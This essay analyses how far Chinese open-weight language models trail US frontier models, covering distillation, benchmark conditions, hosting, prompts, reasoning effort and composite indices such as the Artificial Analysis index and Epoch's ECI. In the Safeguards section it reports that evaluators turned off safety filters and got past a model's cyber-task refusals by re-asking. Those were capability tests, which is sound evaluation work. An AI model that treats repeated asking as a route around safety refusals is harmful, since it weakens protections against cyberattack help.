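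The shortage may also affect pre-training more than post-training. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Kimi K3's pre-training was about eight months behind, and judges its post-training closer to the frontier. The estimate relies on math problems that a model has to answer without working through them first. If the estimate is right, Kimi K3 should lag most on skills that depend on pre-training and least on those that models learn in practice environments.

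In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, the newsletter writer aiproem relays a similar explanation from people in China. They said DeepSeek releases a strong pre-trained model and other Chinese companies close the remaining gap in post-training. This account is second-hand, and it doesn't fit Moonshot, which pre-trains its own models.

### What distillation carries over

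Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using Fable's outputs to improve Kimi K3. These are allegations from a competitor and from an official of a rival government. No published evidence shows how much any of the three companies gained.

Dean Ball doubts that distillation can explain Kimi K3's performance, although he works for OpenAI and might be expected to argue the opposite. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs only near the end of training. Outputs from older Claude models had been available for much longer.

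Experiments do show that distillation works. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own R1. Epoch AI lists the results, with model size in billions of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token:

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
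| Distilled Qwen, medium | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled model with 7 billion parameters is about equally far behind R1 on MATH, GPQA Diamond and AIME when the gap is measured by the odds of a correct answer. R1's odds are 2.8 times the smaller model's on MATH, 2.6 times on GPQA Diamond and 3.2 times on AIME. In percentage points, the smaller model is 4.5 behind on MATH and 22 behind on GPQA Diamond, but the gap on MATH is compressed because R1's score is close to the maximum. The difference between those two gaps therefore doesn't show that distillation transferred mathematics much better than science.

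The amount of computing power that distillation saves is better evidence that it transfers some abilities more than others. Epoch AI compared the distilled models with ordinary ones that had the same scores. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less to reach a given MATH score. For broad ability, Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed by several times, which is probably too little to make up for a tenfold shortage.

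A follower with limited computing power can catch up most easily on a few narrow skills. Its model may then look specialized because those skills were the easiest to copy, even if the developer had no preference for them. Copying also has limits in agentic work. Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites on this point, argues that models learn to reason in varied environments largely through their own trial and error, so a follower still needs its own environments.

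### Whether safety filters explain weak cyber scores

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the model's weak results on cyber tests. Anthropic's safety filters block requests for help with advanced cyberattacks. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's outputs, the training data would have included many examples of programming and office work but few of hacking. AISI and CAISI turned off such filters when they tested the American models, so those models' scores reflect skills that ordinary users, including anyone copying the models, can hardly access.

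scaling01 makes a similar argument about GLM-5.2, which came close to Opus 4.8 on many coding benchmarks that Z.ai reported but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated attacks. If filters are the cause, models trained on Claude's outputs should be weak wherever Claude refuses to help, and stronger elsewhere.

Kimi K3's other results don't follow that pattern. Safety filters aren't meant to block mathematics, so the model's weakness in research mathematics needs another explanation. Fable refused most of the tasks on GeneBench-Pro, a test of computational biology, so Moonshot could have copied little from it there. Yet Kimi K3 beat both Opus and GPT-5.5 on that test, according to Mowshowitz.

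GLM-5.2 may not support the argument either. CAISI found that its cyber skills matched a newer American model than its overall ability did, and filters would have produced the opposite result. Filters could still have held it back on longer attacks, since they block the most advanced requests.

Mowshowitz also quotes security testers and other users who offer different explanations. Some suspect that open-weight models are still weaker at complex reasoning. Others suspect that the models' developers left cyber tasks out of training or deliberately limited the models' cyber skills. Weaker reasoning seems the most likely main cause, because it would explain Kimi K3's poor results in both hacking and research mathematics. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was already weak in both areas seven months before Anthropic released Fable 5.

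## How the way a test is run changes the lag

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro solved 80.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as the 80.8% it listed for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model about two months older. Those scores put V4 Pro's lag at about two months. When CAISI ran the benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%, which puts the lag at more than two months.

CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget. If a change in conditions lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the follower still matches roughly the same older model, so the lag barely changes. Here the lag changed because V4 Pro lost seven points under CAISI's conditions and Opus 4.6 lost only two.

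### Private and public tests

A follower's lag also depends on whether developers can see the test beforehand. *How far behind are open models?*, which Ihle (2026) announced in May, compares open-weight and closed models on eight private and nine public benchmarks. Open-weight models trailed by 8 to 10 months on the private tests and by 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

For most benchmarks, the researchers set score levels at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. The lag at each level is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model reaching it. Each level that both types of model have reached gives one data point, dated to the open model's release. If the same two models are the first to reach several levels of a benchmark, only one of those levels counts. The 17 benchmarks produced about 110 data points.

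Few benchmarks have tested every important model, and a missing one can make the measured lag start or end too late. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore reviewed each level and rejected those where an untested model would probably have changed the result. The researchers overruled some of its decisions, in each case to keep a level it had rejected.

This method can give a longer lag than matching the newest open model to a single closed one. An open model that scores far above its predecessors can catch up with several closed models at once, including some released long before it. A reader asked what would happen if V4 Pro scored 40% or 52% on the official version of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers agreed that it would end a five-month lag behind models from November 2025, and also a lag of eight or nine months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. The study would count both lags, although V4 Pro's own lag would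 be five months.

Luck also lengthens the measured lag. The first model to reach a level has often scored a little above its true ability. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to reach a level early by luck.

Both effects also apply to public tests, so they don't by themselves explain why the lag on private tests is nearly twice as long. The effects may be stronger on private tests that rarely include open models. According to the same reader, the latest Chinese model METR had tested was from November 2025, and the latest on ARC-AGI-2 was from January 2026.

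The study's trend is more certain than its exact figures. On both private and public tests, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The two groups of tests share no benchmarks, so a fault in one test is unlikely to have caused the trend.

### Who ran the 17 tests

The researchers also checked where each benchmark's scores came from, and whether one independent tester had run every model under comparable conditions.

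| Benchmark | Access | Who tested the models | Independent and comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | Public | Epoch AI | Yes |
| GSM8K, MMLU | Public | Mostly the developers | No |
| MMLU-Pro | Public | TIGER-Lab, plus outside submissions | No |
| Terminal-Bench | Public | Outside submissions with various harnesses | No |
| Aider Polyglot | Public | Its creator, plus outside submissions | Partly |
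| Humanity's Last Exam | Public | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI; other sources for most open models | Partly |
| WeirdML | Private | Ihle | Yes |
| SimpleBench | Private | AI Explained | Yes |
| METR time horizons | Private | METR | Yes |
| FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4 | Private | Epoch AI | Partly: OpenAI can see most problems |
| ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Private | ARC Prize Foundation | Partly: some developers may have seen the tasks |
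| Fiction.liveBench | Private | fiction.live | Partly: grading method undocumented |

Each private test had a single tester, but only three of the nine public ones did. The lag on public tests could therefore be shorter because developers tested their own models under favourable conditions, even if nobody trained on the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects, every data point depends on an open model's score that came from the model's developer or another public source.

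Developers rarely exaggerate their scores on simple tests. Epoch AI ran GPQA itself on frontier models released between 2023 and 2025, and most of its scores closely matched those the developers had reported. Scores on agentic tests can differ more, as V4 Pro's two scores on SWE-bench Verified show.

Comparing only the six benchmarks with independent and comparable scores would be fairer, but the public and private ones test different subjects. The three public ones cover science questions and competition mathematics, while the private ones cover unusual machine-learning problems, common-sense questions and long software tasks. Any difference in lag between the two groups could therefore come from the subjects rather than from whether the benchmark is public.

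The same problem affects the study's analysis by category. The researchers sorted the benchmarks into four categories. The lag was clearly longest in reasoning, but all three reasoning tests are private. Open-weight models may be weak at reasoning, or they may do worse on any test whose questions are secret. The researchers think secrecy matters more, but say they have too little data to conclude much about the categories. Separating the two explanations would require public and private tests of the same subject and similar difficulty.

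### Test material in training

If developers of open-weight models train on public tests, the lag measured on those tests will be too short. The researchers suspect that these developers leave some test questions in their training data, train specifically to do well on the tests, or both. The researchers speculate that the lag on real work is even longer than on private tests, because private tests also consist largely of the kinds of task developers train for.

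American models have seen public tests too. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. Such exposure shortens the lag only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both have seen equally much of a test, the lag may not change.

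A developer can also train for a public test without having its questions, by building practice environments that resemble it. Cloutier and colleagues consider this easy. On their own composite of four agentic tests, Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

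Kimi K3 came second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are entirely private, so earlier exposure to test tasks can't explain all of its strength. Artificial Analysis ran the model through Moonshot's own service, so a poor third-party host can't have lowered its score. However, Moonshot could in principle see the tasks sent through its service, which makes them less secret for its next model.

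Closed developers may have seen some private tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation sends its tasks to closed models through their developers' services but to open models through third-party hosts, so a leak would mainly help closed developers. A closed model that benefits from a leak reaches a given score earlier than it otherwise would, which makes the lag of open models look longer than it is.

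The researchers raise this concern about four of the eight private tests, but it applies to any private test, because evaluators can't run a closed model without sending it the questions. They can test only open-weight models entirely on their own computers.

### Hosting and compression

To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open-weight models on third-party hosts that promise not to store data. Ihle does this for WeirdML, METR for its time horizons and Epoch AI for FrontierMath. If a host runs a model badly, the model's score falls and its measured lag grows. This mainly affects open-weight models on private tests, so it could explain part of the longer lag on those tests.

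Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested several open models on GPQA Diamond and changed only the host. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder. Some hosts cut answers short, allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, or rejected requests because they were overloaded. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b did equally well at low, medium and high effort.

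The effect on published scores is probably much smaller. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in the experiment, but it normally makes sure almost none remain before publishing a score. However, hosts ran the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3, and evaluators want to test new models right away. If a new open model scores too low to count as catching up, the measured lag keeps growing until a later open model scores high enough.

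Long tasks are probably the most vulnerable to differences in how a test is run. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the checks Moonshot publishes for companies that host its models. The checks include a mathematics contest that requires long answers, because short tests can miss software bugs and losses from compression. They also measure how accurately the model calls tools, since tool-call errors compound over an agentic task.

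Compression, or quantization, stores a model's parameters at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. If compression makes the follower's model worse, the measured lag grows. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai seems to offer customers the 8-bit version. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics contest, so compression probably did little harm.

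CAISI also avoided third-party hosts by downloading the weights of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro and running them on its own cloud servers with the developers' recommended settings. V4 Pro was still eight months behind, about as far as open models trail on private tests in the 17-benchmark study. Bad hosting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for long lags. However, CAISI's check was weaker for V4 Pro than for GLM-5.2, because it reproduced DeepSeek's score only on GPQA Diamond, a short test that uses no tools.

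### Who chooses the tests

Developers now compare models mainly in press releases and blog posts, where they highlight benchmarks they choose, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). A developer that leaves out subjects its model does poorly in makes its lag look shorter, even if every score it reports is correct.

V4 Pro is the clearest case, because CAISI put its lag at two months on DeepSeek's tests and eight months on its own.

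DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on eight of them, and on four of CAISI's nine. It lost about as often on DeepSeek's selection as on CAISI's, but by much less. Its losses on DeepSeek's percentage-scored tests were all under ten points, but it lost by 14 to 17 points on CAISI's CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tests. DeepSeek's selection has no cyber tests or abstract puzzles.

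DeepSeek reported some of V4 Pro's weaknesses, including two tests of very long texts on which it trailed Opus 4.6 by more than nine points. DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months in reasoning, where V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI arrived at two months by counting a near-tie with the newer models as catching up, so part of the disagreement comes from how close two scores must be to count as a match.

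A choice of benchmarks can favour one side even if it is fixed in advance, as CAISI's was. CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight but ran V4 Pro on only one test each in cyber and abstract reasoning, so each of those tests counts for more than any single mathematics contest. V4 Pro did badly on both. An evaluator that left out cyber would probably have found a shorter lag.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as a US government body, may have a political agenda. Its main objection is that CAISI found a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant one. The 17-benchmark study, which has no connection to the government, also found that the gap had widened since January 2025, so CAISI's trend isn't just a product of its own choice of tests.

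### Prompts and reasoning effort

On simple question-and-answer tests, the exact prompt usually makes little difference to a modern reasoning model's score. Epoch AI tried different prompts and degrees of randomness with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on a test with only 198 questions.

GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without Z.ai's prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Some of the gain may come from answers that are easier to grade, not from better mathematics. On the PUMaC contest, the drop would take GLM-5.2 from 96% to between 86% and 91%, below the 93% scored by OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI's mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro are unchanged from its May evaluation, so it probably used the prompt only for GLM-5.2. That would make GLM-5.2's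 lag shorter than if every model had been given the same prompt.

DeepSeek likewise used a special prompt to get V4 Pro to reason more deeply about mathematics, asking the model to prove rigorously that its answer is correct.

Reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works before answering, can matter far more than the prompt. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro at three settings:

| Test | No reasoning | High effort | Maximum effort |
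|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Apex (harder mathematics) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

Testing the trailing developer's model at less than its maximum reasoning effort makes the lag look longer, particularly on difficult tests. Without reasoning, V4 Pro would appear very far behind in mathematics but only slightly worse at software engineering. The difference between high and maximum effort is small except on the hardest problems and Terminal-Bench.

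CAISI ran V4 Pro at maximum reasoning effort on SWE-bench Verified and got 73.6%, the same score DeepSeek got with reasoning turned off. CAISI's other testing conditions lowered the model's score by as much as turning off reasoning did in DeepSeek's tests.

### Harnesses and token budgets

Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It also finds that weaker models depend more on the harness. A poor harness therefore tends to make the lag look longer, even if every model uses it.

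Benchmarks disagree partly because some harnesses cause a model to lose its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek's V4 Pro normally keeps all its reasoning during an agentic task, but in an ordinary conversation it discards that reasoning whenever the user sends a new message. Some harnesses, such as Terminus, pass tool output to the model as if a user had written it, so V4 Pro may lose its reasoning after every step. DeepSeek recommends using a non-reasoning mode with such harnesses.

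The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, nevertheless uses Terminus-2 for every model it tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* argues that a uniform setup is the fairest way to compare models. This setup prevents developers from gaining an advantage with specially tuned software, but it could disadvantage V4 Pro if Terminus-2 handles tool output the way DeepSeek describes.

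The interface used to reach the model can matter as much as the harness. MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated customer. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. These figures come from different tests, but they suggest that a follower can lose more than the leader when an evaluator uses the standard interface for every model.

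AISI acknowledges a similar bias in its cyber tests. It made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Its estimate of the lag, four to seven months, may therefore be a little too long.

A tight token budget hurts models that need more tokens to finish a task. On AA-Briefcase, Kimi K3 averaged 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all three had to stop after 60 turns, Kimi K3's score would probably fall the most, and its lag would grow.

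In AISI's tests, the token budget made no difference to the lag. AISI first allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short cyber tasks. It then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models. CAISI set lower budgets of one million tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified, though most input tokens counted as only a fraction of a token. Higher budgets might have helped V4 Pro on those benchmarks, but AISI's result suggests they wouldn't have closed the gap.

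Combining scores from different setups can also distort the lag. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Comparing a follower's new score with a leader's old one would understate the lag. Epoch AI retested key models and by default shows only results from the new version.

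Mixing scores from two evaluators can also make a lag look too long. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI found 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5, while the official scores are about 69% and 85%, because CAISI calculates the total differently. Comparing CAISI's 46% for V4 Pro with the official scores of American models would therefore make V4 Pro look about six points too far behind. The 17-benchmark study left out CAISI's results because the testing conditions differed.

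### Safeguards

CAISI turned off the American models' safety filters when testing their abilities, as UK AISI and CAISI did in their assessment of Kimi K3. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro without such filters, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them that way. In CAISI's tests, all models kept their trained tendency to refuse.

The Chinese models' lag in cybersecurity is longer with the filters off than in a comparison of the public versions. Turning the filters off is the right choice for measuring ability, because a blocked request doesn't show that a model lacks the skill. On SemiAnalysis's GDPx, by contrast, safety restrictions held the American models back, which makes a follower's lag look too short.

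Refusals had little effect on the Chinese models' scores. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, mostly those in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

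## How composite indices combine many tests into one score

Even if a single evaluator ran every test under the same conditions, the tests would give different estimates of how far one developer trails another. Analysts who want a single estimate combine the scores into a composite index. They have to decide how much each test should count, and that decision can change which developer ranks higher.

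Suppose developer A's model scores 95% on a knowledge test and 40% on an agentic test, while developer B's model scores 85% and 55%.

| Weight of knowledge and agentic work | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 67.5 | 70 |
| 60% and 40% | 73 | 73 |
| 70% and 30% | 78.5 | 76 |

B leads with equal weights, but A leads when knowledge counts for 70%. The right weights depend on what the index is for. A company that wants a model to answer its employees' questions has reason to prefer A, and one that wants a model to operate software has reason to prefer B.

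### Weights set by hand

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis chooses the tests and their weights. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up 25% of the index.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce business documents from thousands of files | 15% |
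| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automate workflows across business software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source code well enough for its maintainer to accept | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks at the command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research workflows at the command line | 15% |
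| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) and avoid making up answers (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 difficult questions from many subjects | 10% |

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which has no natural maximum and so can't be averaged directly with percentages. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. A lead of 100 rating points then adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that effect, so the conversion acts as a second, less visible weight.

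In a weighted average, strengths offset weaknesses at a fixed rate. A model that loses ten percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science can make up for it by gaining 15 on HLE-Diamond. Models with very different strengths can therefore get the same total. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language-model architectures, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0. Its category scores range from 13.0 for science to 40.6 for knowledge work, but a model that scored 26.0 in every category would have the same total.

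### What changed between versions 4.1 and 5

Kimi K3 scored its 57 points in July on version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced in June to give agentic work more emphasis. According to scaling01, agentic and short coding tasks make up 58% of that version's weight. This matches the combined weight of four tests: GDPval-AA (20%), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%), a simulated banking service called τ³-Banking (14%) and the scientific programming test SciCode (8%).

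By the same count, version 5 gives such tasks 60%, so the emphasis on agentic work hardly changed. However, a quarter of that 60% is now scientific research.

The tests changed much more, and none of version 4.1's tests remains in the same form. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA and SciCode, and replaced others with harder or cleaner editions. It had already removed the science questions of GPQA Diamond in September because leading models had saturated them (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For the physics test CritPt, it discarded the 30 of 70 problems that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. Tests with private tasks or answers now carry 60% of the weight, up from 45% in version 4.3.

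These changes made open-weight models look much further behind. Artificial Analysis reports that the best of them trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5. It counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. If both figures describe the same models, the new tests and weightings alone made the gap four times as large.

Three tests account for most of the 12 points:

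| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 points |
| The other six tests | – | – | 65% | About 3.5 points |
| Total | 58 | 46 | 100% | 12 points |

Without those three tests, the gap would be five or six points. Kimi K3.1 Pro even had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. An analyst could reasonably call the two models fairly close in office work and programming, but not in science.

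scaling01 objects that nobody should select weights by hand, and that the index ignores how difficult and how informative each test is. But scaling01 also finds that its rankings match users' experience fairly well, and treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Hand-set weights have the advantage of being public, so anyone who disagrees with them can recalculate the total.

Weights can also come from data about how people work. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. For finance and accounting, agentic office work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. A bank could defend those weights more easily than the general index's equal category weights, but they are little help in judging a developer's overall position.

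### Weights that come from the scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no hand-set weights. It relies on item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects a model to get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope of the logistic curve. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected.

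The data cover 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond. It takes 32, such as ARC-AGI-2 and METR's time horizons, from outside leaderboards, and 14 older ones, such as GSM8K, from developers' own reports.

Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI adjusts the scores in three ways. First, it subtracts the effect of guessing. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, 25% becomes zero and 90% becomes 87%. Second, it corrects for known errors in a test. The first version of FrontierMath's Tier 4 had an error rate of 40%, so Epoch AI counts 60% as a perfect score. Third, if a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings or hosts, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This should reduce the harm from a badly configured host, but it also gives models tested more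 often more chances at a lucky score.

Epoch AI can compare models that took different tests. Suppose an old model has scores on tests 1 and 2, and a new model has scores on tests 2 and 3. Test 2 shows how the models compare, and given that comparison, their other scores show how much harder test 3 is than test 1. With enough overlaps, Epoch AI can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they share no test.

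The result is a score with a 90% range. The formula determines only the differences between models, so Epoch AI needs to anchor the scale at two points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Because all the estimates depend on each other, adding a benchmark can slightly change the score of a model that nobody has retested.

### How the ECI scores an uneven model

The ECI does weight its tests, but the weights follow from the fit. Epoch AI gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, as an example:

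| Ability on the ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

An uneven model might score 39% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Its estimated ability would be 140 from WeirdML alone and 150 from ARC-AGI alone. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the formula gives a combined estimate of about 148.5, much closer to the ARC-AGI estimate because ARC-AGI has the steeper curve.

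A benchmark gets a steep slope if its scores rise quickly with the ability that the other benchmarks also measure. One that tests an unusual skill follows the common scale less closely, so it should get a shallow slope or a high noise estimate, and count for less. This is sensible for a measure of general ability, but it means that the ECI tends to give less weight to the strengths and weaknesses that set a developer apart.

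### Counting single tasks

CAISI fits its logistic curve to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and omits the ECI's slope. It chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including older ones such as MMLU-Pro and Cybench that extend the scale further back in time. The formula can also estimate missing results, and CAISI used it this way for the CTF-Archive puzzles it hadn't run on V4 Pro.

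If every task counted equally, the benchmarks with the most tasks would dominate the score. CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified has 489 problems and the mathematics contest OTIS-AIME has 30, so SWE-bench Verified would count about 16 times as much. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI therefore gave each domain the same weight, and each benchmark the same weight within its domain.

If CAISI divided the weight among the nine tests it ran on V4 Pro, each test counted as follows:

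| Domain | Tests | Weight of each test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive | 20% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% |
| Software engineering | PortBench, SWE-bench Verified | 10% |
| Science | FrontierScience, GPQA Diamond | 10% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME, PUMaC, SMT | 6.7% |

V4 Pro did worst on CTF-Archive, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which make up a third of the tests but carry half of the weight. If CAISI had treated abstract reasoning as part of science, ARC-AGI-2 would have counted for about 8% instead of 20%, and V4 Pro would probably have looked somewhat closer to the frontier.

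### Setting the best score to 100

SemiAnalysis's composite is the simplest. Cloutier and colleagues picked four tests for each of their three periods, relying, as they say, on personal taste and popularity. On each test they set the best score of the period to 100 and scale the other scores in proportion. The composite is the plain average of the four results:

composite = average of (100 × model's score / best score)

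The tests for the early period were GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, which consist of word problems, short programs and factual questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 points and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9. The tests for the agentic period are Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking, the web-research test BrowseComp-Plus and the software test DeepSWE.

All four of the newer tests are agentic, so weaknesses in other areas don't lower a model's score. This helps explain how Kimi K3 could score higher than Fable 5 on the composite, which doesn't include research mathematics or hacking.

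Dividing each score by the best score on that test makes hard tests count for more. In the example of developers A and B, the best scores are 95% in knowledge and 55% in agentic work, so a percentage point becomes worth 1.05 points on the knowledge test and 1.8 on the agentic one. With equal weights, B's lead grows from 2.5 points to more than eight. With weights of 70% and 30%, A led before the rescaling, but B now leads by 92.6 to 91.8, even though the underlying scores and the stated weights are the same.

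A new record on a test also lowers every other model's composite score. If the best score rises from 60% to 80%, a model that scored 48% falls from 80 points to 60 on that test. The meaning of a point also changes between periods, because the tests and the best scores differ. Cloutier and colleagues contrast a gap of 35.8 points at the start of the early period with 12.1 at the start of the reasoning period, but these come from different tests. Their catch-up times in months are easier to compare.

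### Choosing tests instead of weights

With IRT, analysts don't have to set a weight for every test, but they still choose the tests, and that choice has much the same effect. This is clearest in CAISI's formula when it has no extra weights. The formula assigns each model the ability at which the expected number of solved tasks equals the actual number. If all models attempt the same tasks, their order depends only on how many each one solves. Task difficulty affects the order only when models have attempted different tasks.

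Suppose A and B attempt 1,000 tasks, with the same success rates as before:

| Tasks in the collection | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 knowledge, 500 agentic | 675 | 700 |
| 700 knowledge, 300 agentic | 785 | 760 |

B leads in the first collection and A in the second, just as with weights of 50% and 70% for knowledge. Whoever assembled the tasks set no weights, but their mix of tasks decided the order. They may not have noticed this effect, and may have included more knowledge questions because those are easier to write than agentic tasks.

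The mix of tests still affects the ECI, even though slopes and noise make the calculation more complicated. The tests also define the general ability against which Epoch AI estimates the slopes. If most benchmarks tested mathematics, the common scale would largely measure mathematical ability, and the mathematics tests would tend to have the steepest slopes.

Kimi K3's poor hacking skills, for example, should lower its ECI score only a little, because only two of the index's 59 benchmarks, ExploitBench and Cybench, are cyber tests. They would lower its score much more in CAISI's index, where cyber is a whole domain. The ECI also leaves out Kimi K3's WebDev Arena result, which is one of its best. Epoch AI excludes WebDev Arena and similar rankings because its formula only works with scores between 0 and 1, and Elo ratings have no such limits.

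In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch AI staff member said that the organization planned to let users define their own subset of benchmarks in case they disagree with its choices. Anthropic has in effect done this by applying the same method to a mixture of its own and outside tests, according to hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so scaling01 had to convert Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview.

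### Specialized models and missing scores

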